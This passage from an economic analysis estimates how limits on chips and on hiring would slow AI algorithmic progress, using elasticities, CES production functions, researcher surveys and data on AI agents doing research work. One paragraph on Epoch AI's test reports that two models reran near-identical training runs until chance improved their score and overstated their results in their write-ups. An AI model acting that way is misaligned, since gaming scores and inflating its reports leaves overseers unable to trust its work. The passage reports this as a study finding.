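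Developers' spending points to a higher number. As explained earlier, if a company chooses its inputs well, the elasticity of research effort for each input equals that input's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves about two-thirds for compute. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 are consistent with this. It spent about $9.7 billion in total, including $2.9 billion on everything other than the two kinds of compute. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone to research staff, R&D compute would have been 59 per cent of research spending, although this figure would be lower if the accounts leave out share-based pay.

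The two approaches can be reconciled if survey respondents are thinking about the speed of progress. In the growth equation, the response of progress to compute is λ times compute's weight in research effort, so a weight of 0.67 and a λ of 0.6 give 0.4. Erdil and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.39, for the response of Stockfish's progress to the number of tests. If respondents mean research effort alone, however, the two approaches do disagree.

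Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey that would help separate the two. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers that doubling compute would speed up progress by 32 per cent and doubling both would do so by 52 per cent. The second answer implies a λ of 0.6, because 2^0.6 is 1.52. The first implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute, and dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives compute a weight of 0.67.

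The next table shows how much the choice of exponent matters on the first day of a cut, for a developer whose algorithmic efficiency had been growing 3-fold a year. It assumes that each exponent captures the full effect of experiment compute on the speed of progress.

| Exponent | Basis | Pace after losing half of experiment compute | Pace after losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | AI Futures Project | 2.3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
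| 0.43 | *AI 2027* survey | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | Assumption | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.67 | Share of spending, with λ of 1 | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |

For a 50% cut in compute, the choice of exponent affects the estimate much less than uncertainty about the current pace does. The estimates for a 90% cut are less reliable, because a constant exponent implies that every halving of compute slows progress by the same proportion. That is doubtful if staff run out of useful work that needs few chips.

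Barnett's list offers a rough check, if each innovation counts equally. Lowering the cap a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^21 operations, removes half of the 36 innovations, which implies an exponent of only 0.1. For the eight innovations from 2024, lowering the cap tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^23, leaves three, which implies an exponent of 0.43. The exact match with the survey is luck, because a tenfold reduction from 4 × 10^23 would leave only one of the eight, for an exponent of 0.9. Including the older innovations makes compute look less important than it was in 2024, but eight cases are too few to show how important it has become.

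The exponents can also be used to estimate how much the slower growth in chip supply might already be slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose experiment compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, as total chip capacity did from 2022, and now grows 2.5-fold. With an exponent of 0.4, the logarithmic growth rate of research effort falls by 0.11. If the return to research is 1, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3-fold a year to 2.7-fold. With an exponent of 0.67, it would slow to 2.5-fold. Present methods could not detect a change that small. It may not have happened yet at the leading developers, whose compute has been growing faster than the world's.

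A general shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress more than these exponents suggest, because developers would also have less compute to run AI research agents.

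## Research staff: hiring limits, talent and AI that does research work

A limit on hiring would affect a smaller part of research effort than a shortage of chips would. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models, according to the estimate in the previous section, and staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. But pay is a crude measure of what researchers contribute, and AI agents now do some of their work.

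### Staff growth and hiring limits

Cunningham and colleagues base their range for staff growth, 2- to 3-fold a year, on two headcounts, one for frontier developers from 2023 to 2025 and one for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Both include sales, legal and support staff, whose numbers rise as a company gains customers, so the number of researchers may have grown faster or slower than total staff. Even "researcher" can be a broad term, and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) it means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

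Suppose research staff double every year and experiment compute triples, with staff given a weight of one-third in research effort and compute two-thirds. Research effort then grows 2.6-fold a year. If hiring stops, it grows 2.1-fold a year, and if compute stops growing instead, it grows 1.3-fold. With a return to research of 1, these are also the long-run rates of algorithmic progress. The hiring freeze therefore cuts the logarithmic rate of progress by about a quarter, and the compute freeze cuts it by about three-quarters.

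The freeze would probably do less damage at first than this calculation implies. In a company that doubles its staff every year, at least half the people have been there less than a year, and experienced colleagues spend time training them. When hiring stops, that time becomes available for research and the average researcher becomes more experienced.

A company can also run short of researchers without any formal limit on hiring. Researchers take years to become experienced, so the supply of experienced ones is nearly fixed over a year or two, and a company that offers higher pay mostly attracts them from its rivals. If a company's payroll triples in a year while average pay rises by half, its staff only doubles. For the whole field to double its staff in that time, the added people would have to be largely newcomers.

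Visa rules similarly harm one company or country more than they harm the field. A researcher who cannot get a visa may work for the same company from a foreign office, or join a competitor abroad. A hiring limit on every developer would be different, because the researchers it excluded would have nowhere else to do the same work.

### Number, speed and taste

Besides duplicated discoveries, the parallelisation penalty also arises because some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Moonshot's staff could choose and then test a correction for Muon's growing parameters only after a larger run had revealed the problem.

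A project of ten experiments takes 20 weeks if each experiment takes a week to run and a week to interpret, and the next can't be planned until then. With twice the staff, the company could run a second project alongside it, but the first would still take about 20 weeks. If the original staff could interpret results twice as fast, the first project would take 15 weeks. Forecasters therefore distinguish an increase in the number of researchers from an increase in their speed, which they call a serial speed-up. A given increase in speed helps more than the same proportional increase in numbers, because it doesn't lead researchers to duplicate more of each other's work.

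The quality of research staff matters too, particularly their *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. If its staff learned to recognise half of the failures in advance, and replaced them with ideas screened in the same way from a pool of the same average quality, they would get nearly ten improvements with the same compute. A hard-working researcher with poor taste can slow progress by using compute that a colleague would have used better.

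This makes headcount a poor measure of what a company loses when people leave. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and later surpass human experts, averages taste over the whole staff. If the top 0.3 per cent of researchers each had 3.7 times as much taste as their colleagues, losing them would lower that average by less than 1 per cent. The loss to the company could be far larger, because such people often choose what everyone else works on. A company that lost a tenth of its staff but kept its best research leaders might barely slow down.

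### How much labour is worth

In the AI Futures Project's model, which separates coding from research taste, 100 times as much coding labour would roughly double research effort, an exponent of 0.15. Unlimited coding labour would raise effort at most about 15-fold, because experiments would still need chips and someone would still have to choose them. The 15-fold ceiling is little more than a guess, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 to about 200.

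Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considered a similar case, in which AI supplies abundant thinking of every kind but compute stays limited. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were unsure. Much of the gain would come from using chips better, by having fewer subtle bugs, choosing better experiments and stopping unpromising runs earlier.

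Another estimate gives labour much more weight. In an analysis for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Kwa (2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of AI research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The next table applies these exponents, and the one implied by spending, to a developer whose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year.

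| Exponent | Kind of labour | Pace after losing half | Pace after losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Amount of coding (AI Futures Project) | 2.7-fold a year | 2.2-fold a year |
| 0.33 | All research staff (share of spending, with λ of 1) | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.55 | Speed of every researcher (Kwa) | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of labour changes. A company that loses half its coders can still keep everyone who decides what to test, but if all its researchers work at half speed, those decisions slow down too. The middle row is probably the most relevant to an ordinary hiring limit, although that depends on whether companies have judged the value of their staff correctly.

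### The slow corporation

If the smallest exponent held for large losses, a company with a hundredth of its present coding labour would keep half of its research effort, which would be strange.

The "slow corporation" thought experiment tests such intuitions. It supposes that a company has its normal stock of chips, but its researchers think, read and write 50 times more slowly than usual, so they do about a week's work in a year. With an exponent of 0.55 the company would keep 12 per cent of its normal research effort, and with 0.15 it would keep 55 per cent. The second figure is very hard to believe, because in a week the staff could plan perhaps one round of large experiments and would not have time to learn from it, so most of the computing would be wasted.

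People who use this argument are usually interested in automation. They reason that if making researchers 50 times slower would eliminate nearly all of a company's progress, making them 50 times faster should speed up progress greatly.

That last step is the weakest. Very slow researchers leave chips idle, but very fast ones have to wait for chips, so making them even faster gains little. How quickly the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution, which the next section covers. The slow corporation therefore does not rule out a ceiling of 15-fold, or even 2-fold, on what extra labour can achieve. But a hiring limit moves a company towards the slow corporation, so losing staff could still slow research even if adding a great deal of AI labour would speed it up only slightly.

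Another reply is that the company could adapt by using its chips to do more of the searching. Staff could write one program that tries thousands of settings, or repeatedly alters the best designs found so far, and leave it running for months. This would help, but staff would still have to decide what the program may vary and how it scores the results, and its discoveries might fail in larger models. A company with many researchers and few chips seems to have no equivalent remedy, since thought cannot easily replace a large test.

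It also matters that the slow corporation loses speed rather than people. A company with a fiftieth of the usual staff, working at normal speed, could keep its most talented researchers and would have a full year to plan one experiment after another. It would surely outperform the slow corporation, though nobody knows by how much. Any realistic hiring limit would be milder than either case.

### What researchers said limited them in 2022

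Surveys of researchers are another source of evidence on which input is scarcer. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. They contacted people who had published in leading conferences and journals, and people in technical AI jobs, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

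Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Fifty-two per cent gave large amounts of compute that rating, and 51 per cent gave it to unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in two years.

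The survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is evidence about AI research in general and much weaker evidence about the frontier. Two-thirds of those who answered in full worked at universities, and researchers at today's leading developers use far more compute than almost anyone in the survey did. Still, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute. CSET notes that the heaviest users of compute worried about it most and more often made it their first priority for extra money.

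The wording also makes talent look more important. Almost anyone would agree that skill is important to a good project, but that doesn't show how much another ten researchers would add. The budget question is closer to what a hiring limit would affect, because it is about additional spending.

Respondents also answered questions about the field's progress, and 59 per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven it over the previous decade. Only 40 per cent expected compute to drive it over the next decade. The figure for better algorithms rose from 31 per cent for the previous decade to 53 per cent for the next, while the figure for more researchers hardly changed, from 32 to 35 per cent.

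### How much research work AI does

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher was using over $600 of model output a day, or about $150,000 in a working year. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day.

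According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding, described earlier, happened over about the same period.

However, an hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, so the agents contributed much more to coding than to research judgment.

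### Self-reported gains

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about what AI tools add to their work. The survey distinguished speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters, the work has become much faster and only slightly more valuable.

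The median respondent reported a 3-fold gain in speed. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. For one of these questions, the median estimate was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5-fold for March 2027.

Respondents could easily have misjudged their gains. In METR's controlled trial of early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains in value of at least 10-fold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed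 took part.

The larger, 4-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff comes from a poll of 130 people in early 2026. METR suspects that such polls lead people to think about speed, which would inflate the figure. Anthropic put the acceleration of its overall AI progress at "well short of" a doubling. Both estimates could be roughly right, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

Controlled trials, which should settle the matter, have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its earlier trial, some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR considers the resulting estimate a poor guide to the true effect.

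### Inferring productivity from code

Kwa uses code output, rather than people's opinions, to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest model research output is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of all other work. Under that model, 8 times the code gives 2.8 times the research.

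Kwa's estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other work, and stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would respond to faster coding by shifting time to other useful work, so code output could have risen 8-fold only if AI had made coding more than 8 times faster. If code were a good substitute, researchers would code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce 8 times the code.

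Code quality is a bigger problem. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, as a small and imprecise sample suggested, the true increase is 4.4-fold. Adjusting for AI's smaller benefit on the most important code lowers the gain in research output to about 2-fold. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa settles on about 2.5-fold, but notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

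With the exponent of 0.55, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would speed up AI research as a whole by a factor of about 1.7. Doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain in productivity. On these numbers, Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code is consistent with its statement that overall progress has not doubled.

According to Epoch AI, contributors to the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8 per cent a year later. This measures the effort the code would have taken, so it has some of the same problems as counting lines.

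### Can AI supply research taste?

People expected AI to take over coding before other parts of research. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Tests in 2026 have mostly supported this.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI that covers a whole research project. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI chips and had to invent a method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper on that method and had no internet access.

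On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for this and excluding improvements that came from chance. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were. A company's researchers would have to check such work, which would cancel part of the time saved.

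GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised details of the paper but still did not fully match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. However, this was a single task with a fixed budget, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on it than those of a year earlier would have.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

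Evidence suggests that AI's taste is improving, at least for smaller choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up is easier than choosing the project, but researchers make many of these smaller choices every day.

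Older evidence in this area quickly becomes less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How far AI loosens a hiring limit

If a company that normally doubles its staff every year stopped hiring, each researcher would have to become twice as productive every year to make up for the missing recruits. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, a 1.5-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, that would replace about 60 per cent of the lost growth in labour. They expected the multiple to rise from 2 to 2.5 over the following year, which would replace about a third.

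Even with AI tools, a company with a hiring limit would fall behind a rival that kept hiring, because the rival's recruits would have the same tools. AI labour makes up for the limit when the company's output is compared with its past output, but much less when it is compared with what the company could have done without the limit. The gap closes only if AI agents can do the work of the people the company couldn't hire.

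A self-sustaining acceleration would make hiring limits nearly irrelevant, because progress would speed up even without new staff. In the calibration described earlier, the threshold is about 15 per cent more research effort for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point, averaged over 16 points, but this measures engineers' productivity. Research effort rises by less because it also depends on chips.

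| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in research effort (exponent of 0.55) | Gain in effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 2.1-fold | 5% |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa) | 1.7-fold | 3% |
| 2-fold (highest median in METR's survey) | 1.5-fold | 2% |

With this exponent, reaching 15 per cent would require each point to make researchers almost 30 per cent more productive. But these figures are averages since February 2025, and later points may well be worth more.

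Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another way to estimate the effect, from what a company spends on running AI researchers. If AI labour is the number of AI researchers multiplied by a measure of their quality, then:

gain in research effort per point = γ × (AI labour's share of research spending)

Here γ (gamma) is the proportional increase in the number of AI researchers that would be worth as much as one extra point of capability. A 2023 study of how developers can trade training costs against running costs implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, AI labour would have to take up half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. The actual share is unknown but probably still far below half, so the threshold has probably not been reached, which agrees with the survey results. The study predates coding agents, so a better measurement of γ could change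 this conclusion.

### AI labour needs chips

Experiments and AI labour both run on chips, so the effect of a limit on chips depends on how much research relies on the two combined. That reliance grows as AI agents take over work from people.

Suppose staff account for 30 per cent of a company's research spending, experiments for 60 per cent and AI labour for 10 per cent. Halving the company's total number of research chips would reduce research effort by 38 per cent, while halving its research staff would reduce it by 19 per cent. If agents then take over more of the work, so that staff account for 10 per cent and AI labour for 30 per cent, halving the chips would reduce effort by 46 per cent and halving the staff by only 7 per cent.

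The company could keep more agents running by cutting experiments further, or keep more experiments running by cutting agents further. It could also sell less model output to customers, which would reduce its revenue. More agents would be of little use without compute for their experiments. OpenAI expects that compute may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks ease. If AI eventually did all the research, research effort would depend only on chips and the quality of the models, and halving the chips would halve it.

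## Whether firms can replace one input with another or use both better

A company that loses most of its chips can have its researchers plan each experiment more carefully, and one that cannot hire can use its chips to test ideas that staff would once have ruled out by thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace the other. The fixed exponents used so far assume that σ is 1, but the only direct estimates for AI companies are 2.6 and about zero.

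### The production function

Economists often assume that σ stays the same however much of each input a firm has. This gives the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

R = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here E and L are experiment compute and research staff, measured as multiples of their present amounts, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. If σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and research effort is a weighted average of the two inputs, so a company with no chips would keep part of its effort. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula becomes E^a × L^(1−a), so each halving of compute reduces effort by the same proportion. If σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and effort equals the smaller of E and L.

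Suppose a developer loses 90% of its experiment compute but keeps all its staff. If the two inputs have equal weights and ρ is −0.4, the compute term is 0.1^(−0.4), or 2.51, and its average with the staff term, which is 1, is 1.76. Raising 1.76 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 0.245, so research effort falls about 4.1-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ and other cuts.

| σ | ρ | Fall in effort with half the compute | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
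|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 17-fold |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.4-fold | 4.1-fold | 26-fold |
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The value of σ hardly matters for a 50 per cent cut unless the inputs are close to perfect complements, but it matters more for a tenfold cut. If λ is 1, a tenfold cut would slow a developer's annual gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.7-fold with a σ of 2.58, 1.4-fold with a σ of 1 and 1.1-fold with perfect complements.

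The rows diverge because the importance of compute changes as it becomes scarce. Before the cut, losing 1 per cent of compute reduces research effort by 0.5 per cent in every row with a positive σ. After a tenfold cut, losing 1 per cent of the remaining compute reduces research effort by 0.72 per cent if ρ is −0.4, but by only 0.2 per cent if σ is 2.58.

The weight on compute matters about as much as σ. With a weight of two-thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending, a tenfold cut in compute reduces effort 4.6-fold if σ is 1 and 5.7-fold if σ is about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4).

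### Estimating σ from what companies buy

When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher. The size of the change depends on σ:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the relative price of compute halves and σ is 1, compute per researcher doubles and the shares of spending on compute and researchers stay the same. If σ is 2.58, compute per researcher rises sixfold, so compute takes a larger share of spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted this equation to 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

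The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 that rose to 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. If this estimate is right, compute and staff are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers might need experiments close in size to the company's final training runs. In this version, the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and staff perfect complements.

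An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Over several years, a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same, while the price of an operation falls tenfold. The compute for its final training runs and its research compute both grow 100-fold. Measured in operations, compute has become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as many operations, each at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, so σ is 0 when compute is measured in experiments.

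The example also shows how much the estimates of σ depend on the growth of research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This would affect the estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the ratio they used was wrong by the same factor throughout. If the invented company's research compute had grown only tenfold, its spending on compute would not have changed, and both methods would have given a σ of 1.

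In the second estimate, the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Perfect complementarity would then mean that all the researchers these companies hired over a decade added nothing to research effort, which is hard to believe. The ratio is also doubtful. According to the estimates described earlier, final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so much of what the press report called training was probably experimentation.

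When Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, the first estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the same estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and staff mild complements. They also use differences in local wages to try to correct for the possibility that better researchers both cost more and use more compute, but this barely changes either estimate. The second estimate stays close to zero in most of their checks, but every version uses the same assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

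The two versions imply very different effects from a limit that shrinks all of a developer's compute. In the first, a tenfold cut in research compute has the same effect whatever happens to final runs. In the second, if final runs also shrink tenfold, the developer can run as many near-frontier experiments as before and loses no research effort. If it protects its final runs and cuts only experiments, it loses nearly nine-tenths of its research effort. The prediction of no loss is probably too optimistic, since the developer would be finding improvements for smaller models than its rivals train. But the second version suggests that a company short of chips should be reluctant to keep its final runs growing by taking compute from research.

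### Evidence from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied mostly on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would soon halt an AI-driven acceleration, citing the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out this argument and replies to it.

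The argument depends on a property of the CES function. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) times its present level unless compute also grows. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, roughly Oberfield and Raval's figure, the ceiling is about 6, so even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could not make progress more than about six times faster. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is about 30.

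Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, cites a later range for σ, 0.5 to 0.7, from Oberfield and Raval. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2, and a tenfold cut in compute would reduce research effort by a factor of 5.5. The ceilings also depend on Davidson's assumption of equal weights. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, the ceilings of 6 and 30 fall to about 3 and 8.

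Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because estimates covering longer periods tend to be higher. A factory that suddenly gets more workers cannot use them well until it has reorganised production, and Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks. Human researchers who lost chips would also adapt, but more slowly. If σ were 0.71 in the first months and rose to 1 as they reorganised, the loss from a tenfold cut in chips would shrink from 4.1-fold to 3.2-fold.

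He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the frontier are informative, and that better algorithms do not let companies run more of these. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that greater efficiency helps experiments and final runs in equal proportion. Davidson answers that over the past decade final runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. His answer has some force, but progress is measured so poorly that a gradual slowdown might have gone unnoticed, and companies were also hiring quickly, which may have offset the scarcity.

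He also objects that economists base their estimates on data that usually cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, and that they count workers without asking whether the workers became smarter or faster. The narrow range is a problem for predicting the effects of a tenfold cut in compute, too. The second objection matters less here, because a chip shortage does not change how clever the staff are.

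Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, partly because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no comparable option. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. But the disagreement matters less than it seems to for a limit on compute. His range of −0.2 to 0 allows ceilings from about 30 to infinity, yet with equal weights a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by between 3.2-fold and 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's figure raises the reduction only to 4.1-fold.

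### What researchers think they could do with the same chips

The interviews described earlier, which Forethought published in 2025, give some idea of how companies might use compute better. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, did the company's work, while compute grew as usual. They also asked how much four improvements would speed up projects.

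| Researcher | No bugs in experiments | Better design | Smaller trials where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.15-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5- to 3-fold |
| 2 | 1.5- to 2-fold | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs | 3.3-fold |
| 3 | 2- to 5-fold | 2- to 4-fold | 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold | 20-fold |
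| 4 | 2- to 5-fold | 2- to 5-fold | "Massively" faster | Little effect | 2.5- to 10-fold |
| 5 | 1.05-fold | 1.1- to 1.15-fold | 1.15- to 1.2-fold | 1.05-fold | 3- to 10-fold |

The first three improvements apply to the experimental part of a project, and the fourth applies to the whole project. The improvements overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Researcher 3's lowest figures multiply to 400, which is 20 times that researcher's estimate of the overall effect.

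Some of the disagreement is about how well companies already work. One interviewee said that choosing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another thought that companies lose a great deal to poor communication and teams working on things of doubtful value. Estimates of the gain from allocating staff and chips better varied the most, from 5 per cent to 10- to 100-fold. Estimates for smaller experiments ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold.

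In the CES function with equal weights and a λ of 1, 900 times as much labour would speed up progress 30-fold if σ is 1, 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 5-fold if ρ is −0.4. The five interviewees' overall estimates are all below 30-fold, which suggests that compute and labour are complements. But a λ below 1 would also produce lower estimates, and the sample is small and was recruited through the interviewers' contacts. The interviewers think the interviewees' views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

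A company facing a chip shortage would not have 900 times as much labour, so it could expect only part of these gains. AI agents could do some of the extra work, such as watching every run for errors, but they would use some of the remaining chips.

### How companies could stretch their compute

The quickest response to a shortage is to move compute from customers to research. Suppose a developer divides its compute as Anthropic did in 2025, with 60 units for research and 40 for customers, and then loses half of the total. If it keeps the same proportions, research gets 30 units and customers get 20. If it then cuts customers to 10 units, research gets 40. That extra third would make up for about three months of lost growth if experiment compute had been tripling every year.

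DeepSeek may already be doing something like this. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that the company had capped free users' daily use and cut off their long conversations to save compute. Limiting free users loses little revenue. Turning away paying customers would leave less money for chips later, and it could free only as much compute as those customers use. Cutting back on final training runs would free even less, because they use such a small part of R&D compute.

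Stopping weak experiments early could save more compute. Suppose a team starts 100 equal trials and abandons the worst 80 after a quarter of the run. This uses as much compute as 40 full trials, so the team can test 2.5 times as many ideas with the same compute. If it could identify the worst 80 immediately, it could test at most five times as many, because the other 20 still have to finish.

Early results can also mislead. Moonshot would have chosen the wrong version of the Muon optimizer if it had stopped its test of weight decay early. But it used much shorter runs to choose a fix for the next problem, so at least one developer already shortens its trials when it thinks shorter ones can answer the question.

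The researchers Forethought interviewed said that companies already routinely begin with small experiments, and that coding time usually limits these more than compute does. A chip shortage would therefore hurt small experiments less than large ones, but for the same reason there may be little compute left to save on them. Some ideas also need large trials. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the innovations that help large models most tend to take the most compute to find and validate.

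A company could also give its best researchers more control over the remaining chips. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. Reassigning people cannot make everyone that good, but it can put the best people in charge of the most expensive experiments. The gain depends on who ran those experiments before. One of Forethought's interviewees thought most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which even badly organised companies would run.

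Most of these gains can happen only once. For a developer whose experiment compute had been tripling every year, doubling the useful results from each chip would make up for 7.6 months of lost growth. After that, research effort would again grow more slowly than without the limit. The estimates of σ may already include some of the gain, because companies' past purchases reflect the ways they found to adapt.

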